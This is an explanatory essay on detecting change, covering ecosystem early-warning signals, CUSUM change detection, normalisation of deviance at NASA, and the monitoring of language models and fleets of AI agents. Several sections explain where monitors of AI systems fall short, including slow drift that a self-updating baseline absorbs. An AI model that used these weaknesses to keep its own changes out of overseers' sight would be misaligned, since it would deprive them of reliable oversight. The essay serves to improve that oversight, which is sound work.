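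According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), a cut in angling could still save the fishery ten years after the shift had begun, but shoreline restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift. The warning signals rose strongly only once the shift was under way, which was early enough to cut angling but decades too late to restore the shoreline.

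The lake equation shows why the speed of the response matters. Suppose r has gone slightly too far, to 0.40, when x is at −0.58. At first x changes slowly, because the terms in the equation almost cancel, and it takes about nine time units to reach 0. Cutting r to 0 within that time brings the clear lake back, because at r = 0 the border is at x = 0 and the lake has not yet crossed it. If r can fall by only 0.001 per time unit, it needs 15 units just to get below 0.385, and the lake has turned cloudy by then.

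A late alarm may be good enough for a robotaxi service, because suspending the service is a quick remedy. The remedy in Darius and colleagues' welfare scenario would be slow, because an authority can't quickly win back lost trust.

Biggs and colleagues suggested looking for a critical level of each indicator and acting when it is reached, instead of waiting for a noticeable rise. That would give earlier warning, but managers would need to know the critical level for their particular system. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) concludes more broadly from the same work that it is unwise to wait for evidence of damage before acting on systems that can tip. This seems right when remedies are slow, and it means the case for acting has to rest on something other than the warning signals.

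### False alarms from studying known collapses

Much of the early evidence came from searching old records for warning signals before known collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this method can find false signals.

The fallacy takes its name from criminal trials. In a 1960s California case, an expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit, and the jury convicted a man who matched. But in a population of many millions, a few innocent people may also match, so the expert's figure wasn't the chance that this man was innocent. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction.

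Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that breeds poorly when its numbers are low, so that it dies out below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so the population never drifted towards a tipping point and any collapse was due to chance in births and deaths. From many runs, they selected the 266 that collapsed and measured variance and autocorrelation before each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the fatal level.

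The collapsed runs were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than the simulated runs as a whole, although the same rules governed all of them. A population can collapse by chance only through an unusual streak of losses. During such a streak, each reading is close to the last and far from the average, which raises both measures. Someone who looked only at the collapses would wrongly conclude that the measures had warned of growing danger, when the populations had been as safe as ever until the losses began.

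This weakens the evidence from the eight ancient climate shifts, because researchers chose those records for the shifts they contain. The shifts could still have been tipping points rather than accidents, since approaching a tipping point would leave the same signals, and the records alone may not be enough to tell which it was. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Wisconsin experiment, because Carpenter and colleagues chose their lake before it changed and caused the change themselves.

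Boettiger and Hastings found one method that did better. They fitted each of the 266 runs with an equation for a system approaching a fold and estimated whether the system's condition was changing. None of the estimated changes differed from zero, so this method gave no false alarms. They caution that it isn't immune to the fallacy, and it works only if the equation is roughly right. Their other paper of that year, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), adds that some kinds of sudden change may come without warning, and that variance doesn't always rise even when a tipping point is near.

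### Nine lakes without an experiment

A fair test of early warning signals needs data from both systems that collapsed and systems that didn't. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) assembled long plankton records from nine lakes in several countries and analysed each lake's plant and animal plankton separately.

They first asked how many of the abrupt changes were true tipping points. A sudden change counted only if it followed a small change in conditions, the plankton showed two distinct levels of abundance, and there were signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton groups met the test. Each was in a different lake, and the other group in that lake did not tip. Several other groups had changed abruptly for other reasons, such as an abrupt change in conditions. The researchers call these classifications a best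 guess, because observation alone can't reveal the equations that govern a lake.

They then ran the warning methods on 44 data series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that didn't. They prepared the data in whichever way gave the best predictions for the lakes that tipped, which favoured the methods. The best method, which combined information from several kinds of plankton, classified about 71 per cent of the yearly series correctly. The uncertainty range was 47 to 87 per cent, so it may have done no better than chance. The classic method, which follows one measure in a moving window, classified only 29 per cent of the yearly series correctly.

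A high detection rate can mislead if a program also raises many false alarms. One version of EWSNet, a machine-learning program, recognised 92 per cent of the monthly series that were heading for a tipping point, but it also raised false alarms for 80 per cent of those that weren't. At those rates, 44 dangerous series and 242 harmless ones would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. A version trained on rescaled data had the opposite problem and missed most of the tipping points.

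Later work doesn't support the idea of a universal warning signal. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, whose review covers lakes, reefs, forests and fisheries, found that the signals worked in some cases and failed in others. They also describe models in which recovery speeds up before the collapse, so variance and autocorrelation fall. In other models, the condition changes too fast for the system to keep up, and the system tips without the usual slowing. They recommend reading the signals as a rough probability that resilience is changing, never as a forecast of when a collapse will come.

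The theory of slowing down is sound for a system that drifts slowly towards a fold, but it is hard to know whether a given system is doing so. An alarm deserves some weight if people know of a feedback loop that could cause a jump, take frequent readings and have a similar undisturbed system for comparison. The absence of an alarm is very weak evidence of safety, because many kinds of collapse would not set one off. These may include a sudden switch caused by random errors, like the one Dufour and colleagues proposed for traffic jams.

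### Tests on artificial agents

Researchers have only begun to apply these measures to populations of AI agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulated communities of language-model agents that live on a limited resource, and varied the agents' values, such as benevolence. It used autocorrelation to judge whether a change in values moved a community closer to or further from a tipping point. The paper reports that changing the values altered the community's stability as well as its average course, and that the difference was detectable in the data over time.

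This compares communities under different conditions, which is easier than warning of a collapse in a single running community. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown that slowing down warned of a collapse in a population of AI agents early enough for someone to prevent it. There is more evidence about what such populations do when they tip.

Artificial agents should be easier to test than lakes in some ways. A researcher can run the same population hundreds of times and count the alarms in the runs that survive as well as those that collapse, as Boettiger and Hastings recommend. The researcher can also disturb a copy slightly and time its recovery, without risk to the original. What to measure is less obvious. Ecologists knew from decades of work on lakes that chlorophyll was a good choice, yet O'Brien and colleagues still found that one group of plankton could tip while another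 in the same water did not.

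## Why statistical monitors catch sudden changes sooner than gradual ones

Any tracked measurement, such as chlorophyll in a lake or prices set by software, fluctuates even when nothing is wrong. Whoever monitors it must decide how far it has to move, and for how long, before that counts as a change. Most monitors look for a shift in the average, though rising variance can also be a sign. Mathematicians worked out decades ago how quickly the best possible monitor can detect such a shift in the average. The delay grows so steeply as the shift gets smaller that a mild fault can do more harm before anyone finds it than a severe one.

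### False alarms against delay

A monitor that reacts to every odd reading finds real changes quickly, but most of its alarms are false. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how aiming for speed makes a monitor "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays. Designers usually decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then make the delay as short as possible within that limit. G is the average number of readings between false alarms when nothing has changed. If G is 10,000, a monitor that takes hourly readings raises a false alarm about every 14 months, and one that takes daily readings raises one about every 27 years.

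The same limit on false alarms can be strict or lax depending on what people count. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied monitors that check a language model's output for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) as the model writes. The texts were about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so a monitor that may wrongly flag only one clean text in a hundred can wrongly flag only about one token in 10,000. The number of monitors also matters. A company with 1,000 monitors, each with a G of 10,000, gets a false alarm on average every ten rounds of readings.

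Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this approach for language models already in use. The operator scores each interaction, for example on reliability or safety, records the normal pattern of scores, and raises an alarm if later scores persistently depart from it. The operator might then call in human reviewers or suspend a feature.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

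The control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s judge each reading on its own. To average only one false alarm per 10,000 readings, such a chart must set its alarm threshold at 3.7 standard deviations above normal. It then takes about four readings on average to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations, but about 6,800 to detect a shift of 0.1. This method works for large, abrupt shifts but ignores recent earlier readings, according to *SPC slides 7*, a lecture from the University of the Aegean.

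In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. His procedure is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose that a figure normally has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone wants to detect a rise of d in the average. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start a total, W, at 0.
2. Take a reading x and subtract d/2, the point halfway between the normal average and the raised one.
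3. Multiply the result by d and add it to W.
4. If W is below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Raise the alarm if W has reached a chosen threshold, h. Otherwise take the next reading.

As a formula,

new W = max(0, old W + d(x − d/2))

The quantity d(x − d/2) measures the evidence of a rise. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading would be if the average had risen than if it hadn't. While nothing is wrong, this quantity averages −d²/2, so W keeps dropping back to 0. After the rise, it averages +d²/2, and W climbs. Without the reset in step 4, years of normal readings would build up a large negative total, which the readings after a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

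For example, suppose d is 1, the threshold is 3, and the readings are 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.5. The total is then 0, 0, 0.7, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.1, and the alarm goes off at the seventh reading. No reading was above 1.6, so Shewhart's chart would not have raised an alarm. The total was last 0 after the second reading, which indicates roughly when the change began. A threshold of 3 is only good for illustration, because it causes a false alarm about every 120 readings. A G of 10,000 requires a threshold of about 7.4.

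### The least possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established how fast any such monitor can be. Take all the monitors that raise false alarms no more than once every G readings on average. When G is large, the smallest average delay that any of them can guarantee, even in the worst case, is about

delay = ln(G) / I

Here I is the average information, or evidence, that each reading adds after the change. If the readings follow a bell curve whose average shifts by d standard deviations, I is d²/2, the rate at which W climbs. As Itkin explains, limiting false alarms to one in G readings requires about ln(G) units of evidence, and each reading adds I units on average.

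If G is 10,000, ln(G) is 9.21. A shift of 3 adds 4.5 units per reading, so the delay is about 2 readings. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.005 units per reading, so the delay is about 1,840 readings. A shift 30 times smaller therefore takes 900 times longer to detect. Raising G to 100,000 to reduce false alarms lengthens either delay by only a quarter.

Suppose the harm done between one reading and the next is proportional to the size of the shift. By this formula, the large fault does about 6 units of harm before the alarm and the small one about 184. In general, the harm is 2 ln(G)/d, so a fault that causes half as large a shift does twice as much harm before the monitor detects it.

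The formula exaggerates the delay for small shifts, however, because it is exact only in the limit as G grows without end. For a shift of 0.01 it gives 184,000 readings, which can't be the least possible delay. A monitor that ignored the data and went off at random once in 10,000 readings would take only 10,000. A closer estimate comes from treating W as a continuous random motion. The threshold h is then the solution of

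eʰ − h − 1 = G × I

and the delay is (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/I. With G still at 10,000, the two methods compare as follows.

| Shift d | Delay by Lorden's formula | Closer estimate of the delay | Harm before the alarm, by the closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 20,467 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,640 | 56 |

So the shift of 0.1 does about nine times as much damage as the shift of 3, instead of thirty times. The most damaging fault has a shift of about 0.03. Below that, total damage falls, partly because the fault is so small and partly because the calculation counts any alarm as a discovery, and a false alarm is likely to occur anyway. If investigators respond to an alarm, find nothing and carry on, the harm continues.

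The closer estimate is near the true minimum. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for every value of G, not just large ones. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) simulated readings that depend on the ones before them and also found that CUSUM's true performance differed from the simple formula by a constant amount.

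The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can detect a change sooner than CUSUM if the change comes long after monitoring begins and several false alarms have already gone off. It adds up the evidence for every possible starting date, while CUSUM uses only the most likely one. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, computed both procedures' delays for a shift in the average of a bell curve and found a significant difference only for small shifts.

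### When nobody knows the size of the shift

Moustakides' proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the monitor's designer knows how they behave both before and after the change. In practice nobody knows beforehand how large the shift will be, and a CUSUM tuned to the wrong size is slower. If it is tuned for a shift of 1 and the real shift is 0.1, the delay is about 2,800 readings instead of 605. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from each reading, which is more than the shift adds, so W still tends to fall and reaches the threshold only after a chance run of high readings. The opposite mistake adds less delay, since a CUSUM tuned for a shift of 0.1 detects a shift of 3 in about 14 readings instead of 2.

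An operator could run both versions at once and either accept roughly twice as many false alarms or raise both thresholds slightly. Lorden suggested checking every plausible size of shift at each step and using whichever fits best. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that when G is large, this method has about the same delay as a monitor tuned to the true size. It takes more computation and a somewhat higher threshold.

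### How close a real monitor comes

Itkin's study shows that a working monitor can be slower than the theoretical minimum. He tested five detectors on 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination, and set each detector to raise one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. From 33 measurements per token, he estimated that each hallucinated token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, which makes the shortest possible delay ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

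The best detector flagged the hallucinations it caught after 11 to 13 tokens. A simple linear detector took 31, and a CUSUM based on the wrong assumption that the measurements followed bell curves took 41. Every detector missed more than two-thirds of the hallucinations at this setting. When Itkin included the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages in these texts average about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often comes after the passage has ended.

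The best detector was a neural network with a memory of earlier tokens, which serves the same purpose as CUSUM's running total. But most of its advantage over the linear detector came from scoring each token better, and only about a quarter came from accumulating evidence. A detector with a better score and no memory already reduced the delay to 18 tokens. If this holds elsewhere, people who want faster alarms should improve how they score each observation before they improve how they combine the scores.

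The floor of 1.3 tokens is doubtful, because Itkin estimated it with the same bell-curve assumption that produced such a poor detector. His results come from one collection of texts, but they suggest that delays in real systems are longer than the table above shows, because each reading probably carries less useful information than the designer thinks.

### A baseline that follows the drift

So far the normal average has stayed fixed. Many monitors instead update their baseline as they go, because normal behaviour changes with the seasons or as a business grows. A common rule is

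new baseline = old baseline + 0.01 × (reading − old baseline)

The baseline is then an average in which recent readings count most and old ones gradually fade.

Suppose the figure drifts upwards by 0.001 standard deviations a day. The baseline follows it but lags slightly behind. Each day the drift widens the gap between them by 0.001, while the update closes 1 per cent of the gap. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, at 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations. After ten years the figure has risen by 3.65 standard deviations and the gap is still 0.1, so the drift alone never triggers an alarm set at a gap of 3. Random noise would trigger it about once every two years without the drift and about once every year and a half with it, a difference nobody would notice.

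A monitor of this kind measures how fast something is changing rather than how far it has moved. With an update weight of w, the gap settles at 3 standard deviations only if the drift is 3w standard deviations a day, which in this example is 0.03, or 30 times the actual drift. A smaller weight would let the monitor detect slower drift, but it would also adjust more slowly to harmless changes. The stock exchanges' 5 per cent bands have the same weakness because they move with the price, and people's sense of what is normal can shift similarly.

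The gradual change can still be measured from the monitor's updates. Each update moves the baseline by a hundredth of that day's gap, so the sum of the daily gaps is 100 times the distance the baseline has moved. Someone who kept that total, or wrote down the baseline's starting value, would find after ten years that the baseline had moved by about 3.55 standard deviations. Keeping either record takes little effort. It is harder to decide how much movement is acceptable, and nobody had to decide that while the baseline updated automatically.

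### What a fixed reference costs

A CUSUM with a fixed baseline, tuned for a shift of 0.1, would detect the same drift in roughly 300 days, when the figure had risen by only 0.3. If each day's harm is proportional to how far the figure has risen, the total harm by then would be about 45 units, compared with about 6,660 after ten years with the self-updating baseline.

Even so, 300 days is a long wait, and little evidence accumulates during most of it. The information in each reading grows with the square of the shift, so a steady drift of c per reading supplies about c²t³/6 units in its first t readings. The first half of the wait therefore yields only an eighth of the evidence. A sudden change of 0.3 would be informative from the first day, and a CUSUM tuned to that size would detect it in about 115 readings.

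Fixed references also have to be accurate. An estimate of the normal average from 100 independent readings will typically be wrong by 0.1 standard deviations. That is as large as the shift the monitor is meant to detect, and the error will add to the running total just as a real change would. Reducing the error to 0.01 standard deviations takes 10,000 readings from a period when everything was normal, and a new system may not have had such a period.

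*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a related problem in a monitor for the training of a small language model. The monitor tracked a measure of how many dimensions the model's internal representations use. It detected every fault the researchers introduced, such as duplicated training data, within 60 training steps. But it also raised false alarms on a healthy run in all three tests, even with thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations. The differences between healthy runs were larger than the variation within each run. In one comparison, one run averaged 814.2 and the others 812.9 and 813.1, while the typical variation within a run was 0.5. A reference drawn from one healthy system can therefore be wrong for another. The usual one-sided version of the monitor missed the duplicated data entirely because it checked for movement in only one direction.

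Legitimate change also makes drift harder to detect. Xie cites work by Helm and colleagues on systems of several agents, where fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. An operator who improves the agents will want a new reference, because otherwise the improvement will set off the alarm. But any drift that has already happened becomes part of the new reference and counts as normal. With a reset every month, the figure in the example never moves more than about 0.03 from its reference. Keeping the original reference alongside the new one avoids this, as long as someone is willing to explain the growing difference between them.

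### A thousand agents, each slightly off

If 1,000 agents all shift by 0.1 standard deviations at the same moment, perhaps because they share an update, separate CUSUM monitors for each agent will be slow to detect it. With a G (the average number of readings between false alarms) of 10,000, each monitor typically takes about 605 readings to detect the shift, and the fleet produces a false alarm about every ten rounds. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm per 10,000 rounds requires a G of about 10 million for each monitor, which lengthens the typical delay to about 1,960 readings. One of the 1,000 monitors will probably go off sooner by chance, but still only after several hundred readings, and its alarm will look like a problem with that one agent.

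The operator can detect the shift much sooner by monitoring the average of all 1,000 agents. If the agents' noise is independent, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√1000, or 0.032. A shift of 0.1 is then 3.2 standard deviations, and CUSUM detects it in about 2 readings.

Correlated noise removes most of this advantage. Suppose any two agents' noise has a correlation of 0.1, because all the agents respond to the weather or to the same swings in demand. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.32, and the shift is only 0.31 of that. Lorden's formula gives a delay of 186 readings, and the closer estimate gives 105. Monitoring even a million agents would take about as many readings, because averaging does not remove the noise they share.

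Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only a few agents. If one agent in 1,000 shifts by 3 standard deviations, the fleet's average moves by 0.003. With independent noise, a monitor on the average takes about 650 readings to detect that change, while the agent's own monitor would detect the fault in about four, even with a G of 10 million. An operator who pools the data has to keep the individual monitors as well, and allow for the false alarms from both.

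### Comparing with agents that did not change

Operators can reduce shared noise by leaving some agents unchanged and monitoring the difference between those agents and the rest. If weather or demand affects both groups equally, its effect cancels out, and the only noise left is each agent's own.

| What the operator monitors | Delay by Lorden's formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1,842 | 605 |
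| Average of 1,000 agents with independent noise | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Average of 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1 | 186 | 105 |
| The same average minus that of 50 unchanged agents | 35 | 26 |
| The same average minus that of 1,000 unchanged agents | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a comparison group of 50 cuts the detection delay by three-quarters. Carpenter and colleagues used Paul Lake as a comparison, and the study of German petrol stations relied on comparison with stations that had not adopted the software.

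The drawback is that some agents have to go without the change, so if it is an improvement, their users miss the benefit until the comparison ends. Detecting slow harm may require a comparison of several years, and commercial pressure to update every agent will usually be strong.

The two groups must also not influence each other. If a petrol station without pricing software raises its prices because a neighbour with the software did, the difference between them shrinks even though drivers are paying more at both. Agents that trade with one another or read one another's output can spread a change in the same way. The comparison also can't reveal harm that both groups share. If the unchanged agents run on the same underlying model as the changed ones, a flaw in that model affects both groups and doesn't show up in the difference.

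### When nobody measures the harm

All these remedies work only if the measurement contains some information about the harm. If the measurement behaves the same way whether or not the harm is happening, then I is zero and no amount of data will help. The monitor will still raise alarms, all of them false, about once every G readings.

A measurement only loosely related to the harm is nearly as bad. Suppose the harm shifts by 1 standard deviation, but the measurement shifts only a tenth as far. Each reading then carries a hundredth as much information, and the detection delay rises from 15 readings to 605. Pooling readings across agents would shorten the delay somewhat if many agents shifted together, but using cumulative totals would not shorten it further because the 605 figure already assumes them.

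A harmful change can also look like an improvement in the measurements. In Darius and colleagues' welfare scenario, a CUSUM on the number of applications would detect the fall as early as possible, but the authority would still think that need was falling. Comparing with an unaffected district would show that the fall was unusual, but not why. The harm is that eligible people go without benefits, and the authority's records don't count them.

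Xie notes that no universal score exists for language models either, so whoever runs a monitor has to choose one linked to the property they care about. In the welfare case, a small survey would provide that score. Suppose that 20 per cent of eligible people don't claim, and that the authority interviews a random 400 eligible people each year. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 2 percentage points, so a rise to 30 per cent would be five standard deviations and would stand out in the first survey after it happened. A rise of one point a year could still be confirmed, but only after several surveys. The interviews cost money every year, even when they find nothing, and the authority won't pay for them until someone suspects that people have stopped applying.

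## Why people and organisations overlook gradual change

Somebody has to suspect slow harm before anyone pays for the survey that would reveal it. That suspicion usually begins when someone notices a change, but people judge what they see against recent experience, which shifts along with the conditions they are judging.

The usual illustration of overlooked gradual change is a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cool water as it is slowly heated to boiling. The story is false, and even if it were true, it would not be evidence about people. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, called it "definitely an urban myth" in The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007). Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed young bullfrogs by about 0.3 °C a minute in a dry metal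 container with a lid they could push open. Fully hydrated frogs left at a body temperature of about 36 °C, roughly a degree below the point at which other frogs in the study could no longer turn themselves over. Only some severely dehydrated frogs stayed. A few nineteenth-century experimenters reported that frogs sat still when heated more slowly, but modern zoologists reject the story.

### How soon strange weather becomes normal

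Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people keep remarking on unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the mainland United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to identify those about weather. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature of 1981–1990 as a fixed reference. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled since then and others had not, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same departure from the reference when it was new and when it had become common.

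In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the reference drew extra comment at first. Where such weeks had recurred for more than five years in a row, they drew no extra comment. The extra comment on unusual heat in hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues infer that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago.

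This works much like a monitor whose baseline updates itself. Suppose that temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year and that people's idea of normal is on average four years old. Every year then seems 0.2 °C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when the total rise is 4 °C. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimate of the baseline to 40 simulations of a century with high emissions and found that, on average, 26 per cent of the years would seem cooler than normal.

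To check whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, in which case they would be overlooking little harm, the researchers scored the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid ones made these posts gloomier, and still did after five to ten years of exposure. People seemed to suffer as much as before but to talk about it less. The study can't show that they had failed to notice, since someone may know that winters have changed and not think it worth a post. It also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suspect that storms, fires and floods are harder to get used to.

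### When a problem becomes more common

Standards of judgement can also shift within a single sitting. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. For about half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50 per cent. For the rest, it fell in steps after the 200th dot, reaching 6 per cent by the 351st, and these students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In later experiments, neither warning students about the change nor offering $10 to the five most consistent prevented this. Participants also widened their definitions of threatening faces and unethical research proposals as these became rarer.

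A widening category makes people see more of a problem than there is, which is the opposite of overlooking it. In the experiment closest to slow-building harm, the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent instead of falling, and students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. By the same process, an inspector who sees more and more worn parts might start to pass some that they would once have rejected, though one small experiment with dots is weak evidence for this. The speed of the change made no clear difference. When blue dots became rare all at once, the students' standard moved about as far as when they became rare in steps, so a sudden change can become normal too if it lasts.

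When people search for something instead of judging items one by one, rarity can make them miss more of it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most visual-search experiments, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Someone watching for a fault that rarely occurs may therefore get worse at finding it.

### Records that make a trend easier to see

A written record lets people see the whole history at once, but some records make a trend more noticeable than others. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed each of 799 Americans a graph of a fictional town's winters from 1939 to 2019. One group saw the average winter temperature, and the other saw only whether the local lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong in both graphs. On a scale of 1 to 10, the lake group rated the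 impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 and the temperature group at 6.6. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.76 and 6.71.

A second experiment suggests a reason. Although the trend in the graphs was steady, 73 per cent of those who saw a lake record reported a sudden shift, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. When a lake goes from freezing in most winters to freezing in few, people tend to see a before and an after. They can more easily attribute a slow rise in temperature to ordinary variation between years. Feelings about the loss of ice-skating may explain part of the difference, particularly where the trend is faint.

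The factory managers could use this by recording each summer whether spare cooling capacity was above some minimum, but it is still better to give the statistical monitoring software the original readings, because a yes-or-no record loses information. Even with the minimum set at the normal average, each entry carries only about 64 per cent (2/π) of the original reading's information about a small shift, so the software would take more than 50 per cent longer to detect the shift from the yes-or-no record.

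Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants saw 80 years of data in one sitting, while people living beside a lake experience one winter at a time. The sudden shift that participants perceived was also an illusion, so a viewer could correctly see that the lake was changing but misjudge when the change began.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

An organisation can drift from its standards even when they are written down and don't depend on memory. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People accept a departure from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

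Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. Engineers had been finding damage to such seals for more than four years.

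| Flight | What engineers found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded about 1.3 mm of a main O-ring some 7 mm thick, although the design allowed for no erosion | It looked like an isolated problem |
| February 1984 | Erosion in more than one joint | Analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 2.3 mm, and a test ring with 2.4 mm missing had still sealed |
| January 1985 | Soot showed that gas had got past main rings, after the coldest launch so far | The backup rings had held, and the cold was exceptional |
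| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Managers imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before every later flight |

Vaughan stresses that each acceptance followed official procedure. Engineers reported a sign of danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became evidence for the next decision. The signs were also mixed, because flights with damage alternated with flights without it. The standard in 1981 allowed no erosion, but by 1984 it allowed as much as a test ring had survived, with a tenth of a millimetre to spare.

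The Rogers Commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk". It also concluded that NASA minimised the problem in briefings as it grew. Vaughan thought that hardly anyone had broken a rule or knowingly gambled with lives. The disagreement matters for prevention, because replacing careless managers will not help if careful ones following the same procedure would have reached the same result. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's view. NASA had different managers by then, but it had again grown used to damage, this time from insulating foam that broke off at launch, until one piece knocked a hole in the wing.

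Her explanation fits the last night before the Challenger launch less well. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight, and the forecast was far colder. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, describes how company executives and NASA project managers rejected the calls for a delay. The engineers had noticed the danger but had no authority to stop the launch, and the Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the written advice, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of the seals.

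They also lacked a chart that included the flights without damage. Seals had suffered damage at 75 °F as well as at 53 °F, so temperature seemed to explain little. The Rogers Commission later plotted all the flights, and its chart showed that all four with joints at 63 °F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about one in 300. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 63 °F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern was visible in the data before the launch.

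### Many small savings and one invisible limit

The shuttle's managers made a series of decisions about one part, but people who make unrelated decisions can also bring a whole system to an accident, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997. In his model, an organisation works within three boundaries. It goes out of business if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to move away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to work to move away from the second. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to the third. People feel cost and effort every day but don't feel how close the organisation is to an accident.

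The boundary is hard to see partly because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a month and four teams check for it independently. If each check misses one fault in ten, a fault gets past all four about once every 833 years. Each team then saves time by switching to a quicker check that misses three in ten. If only one team did this, the interval would fall to 278 years, which still sounds very safe. When all four do it, the interval falls to about ten years. The risk has risen 81-fold, even though each team has only tripled its own misses and the other teams still catch nearly all of them.

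One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people, because it had sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut. The bow was low in the water because the ship didn't fit the port's ramp, and the company was pressing crews to leave promptly. Different people had decided the ship's design, the port, the loading and the timetable, each for sensible reasons.

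Rasmussen's model is qualitative. Nobody can plot a real organisation's position in it before an accident, and almost any accident can be made to fit it afterwards. The model is still useful for choosing remedies. The same pressures may use up any extra margin, so Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible to the people who work near it.

### Who pays for acting early

Even people who can see the boundary may have good reasons to leave the problem to someone else. Suppose a department head in the factory could prevent a breakdown this year by spending $50,000 on cooling. A breakdown has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year and would cost $1 million, split equally among five departments. The cooling would save the company $100,000 on average, twice its cost, but only $20,000 of that would go to the head's own department. The department would therefore lose $30,000 on average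 by paying for it. A head who expects to change jobs before the ninth summer has even less to gain.

It is also hard to get credit for prevention. If the plant keeps running, nobody can tell whether the new cooling was necessary, but everyone can see who spent the money. Voters seem to judge governments similarly. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to delay spending until after a disaster.

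### Does drift look obvious only in hindsight?

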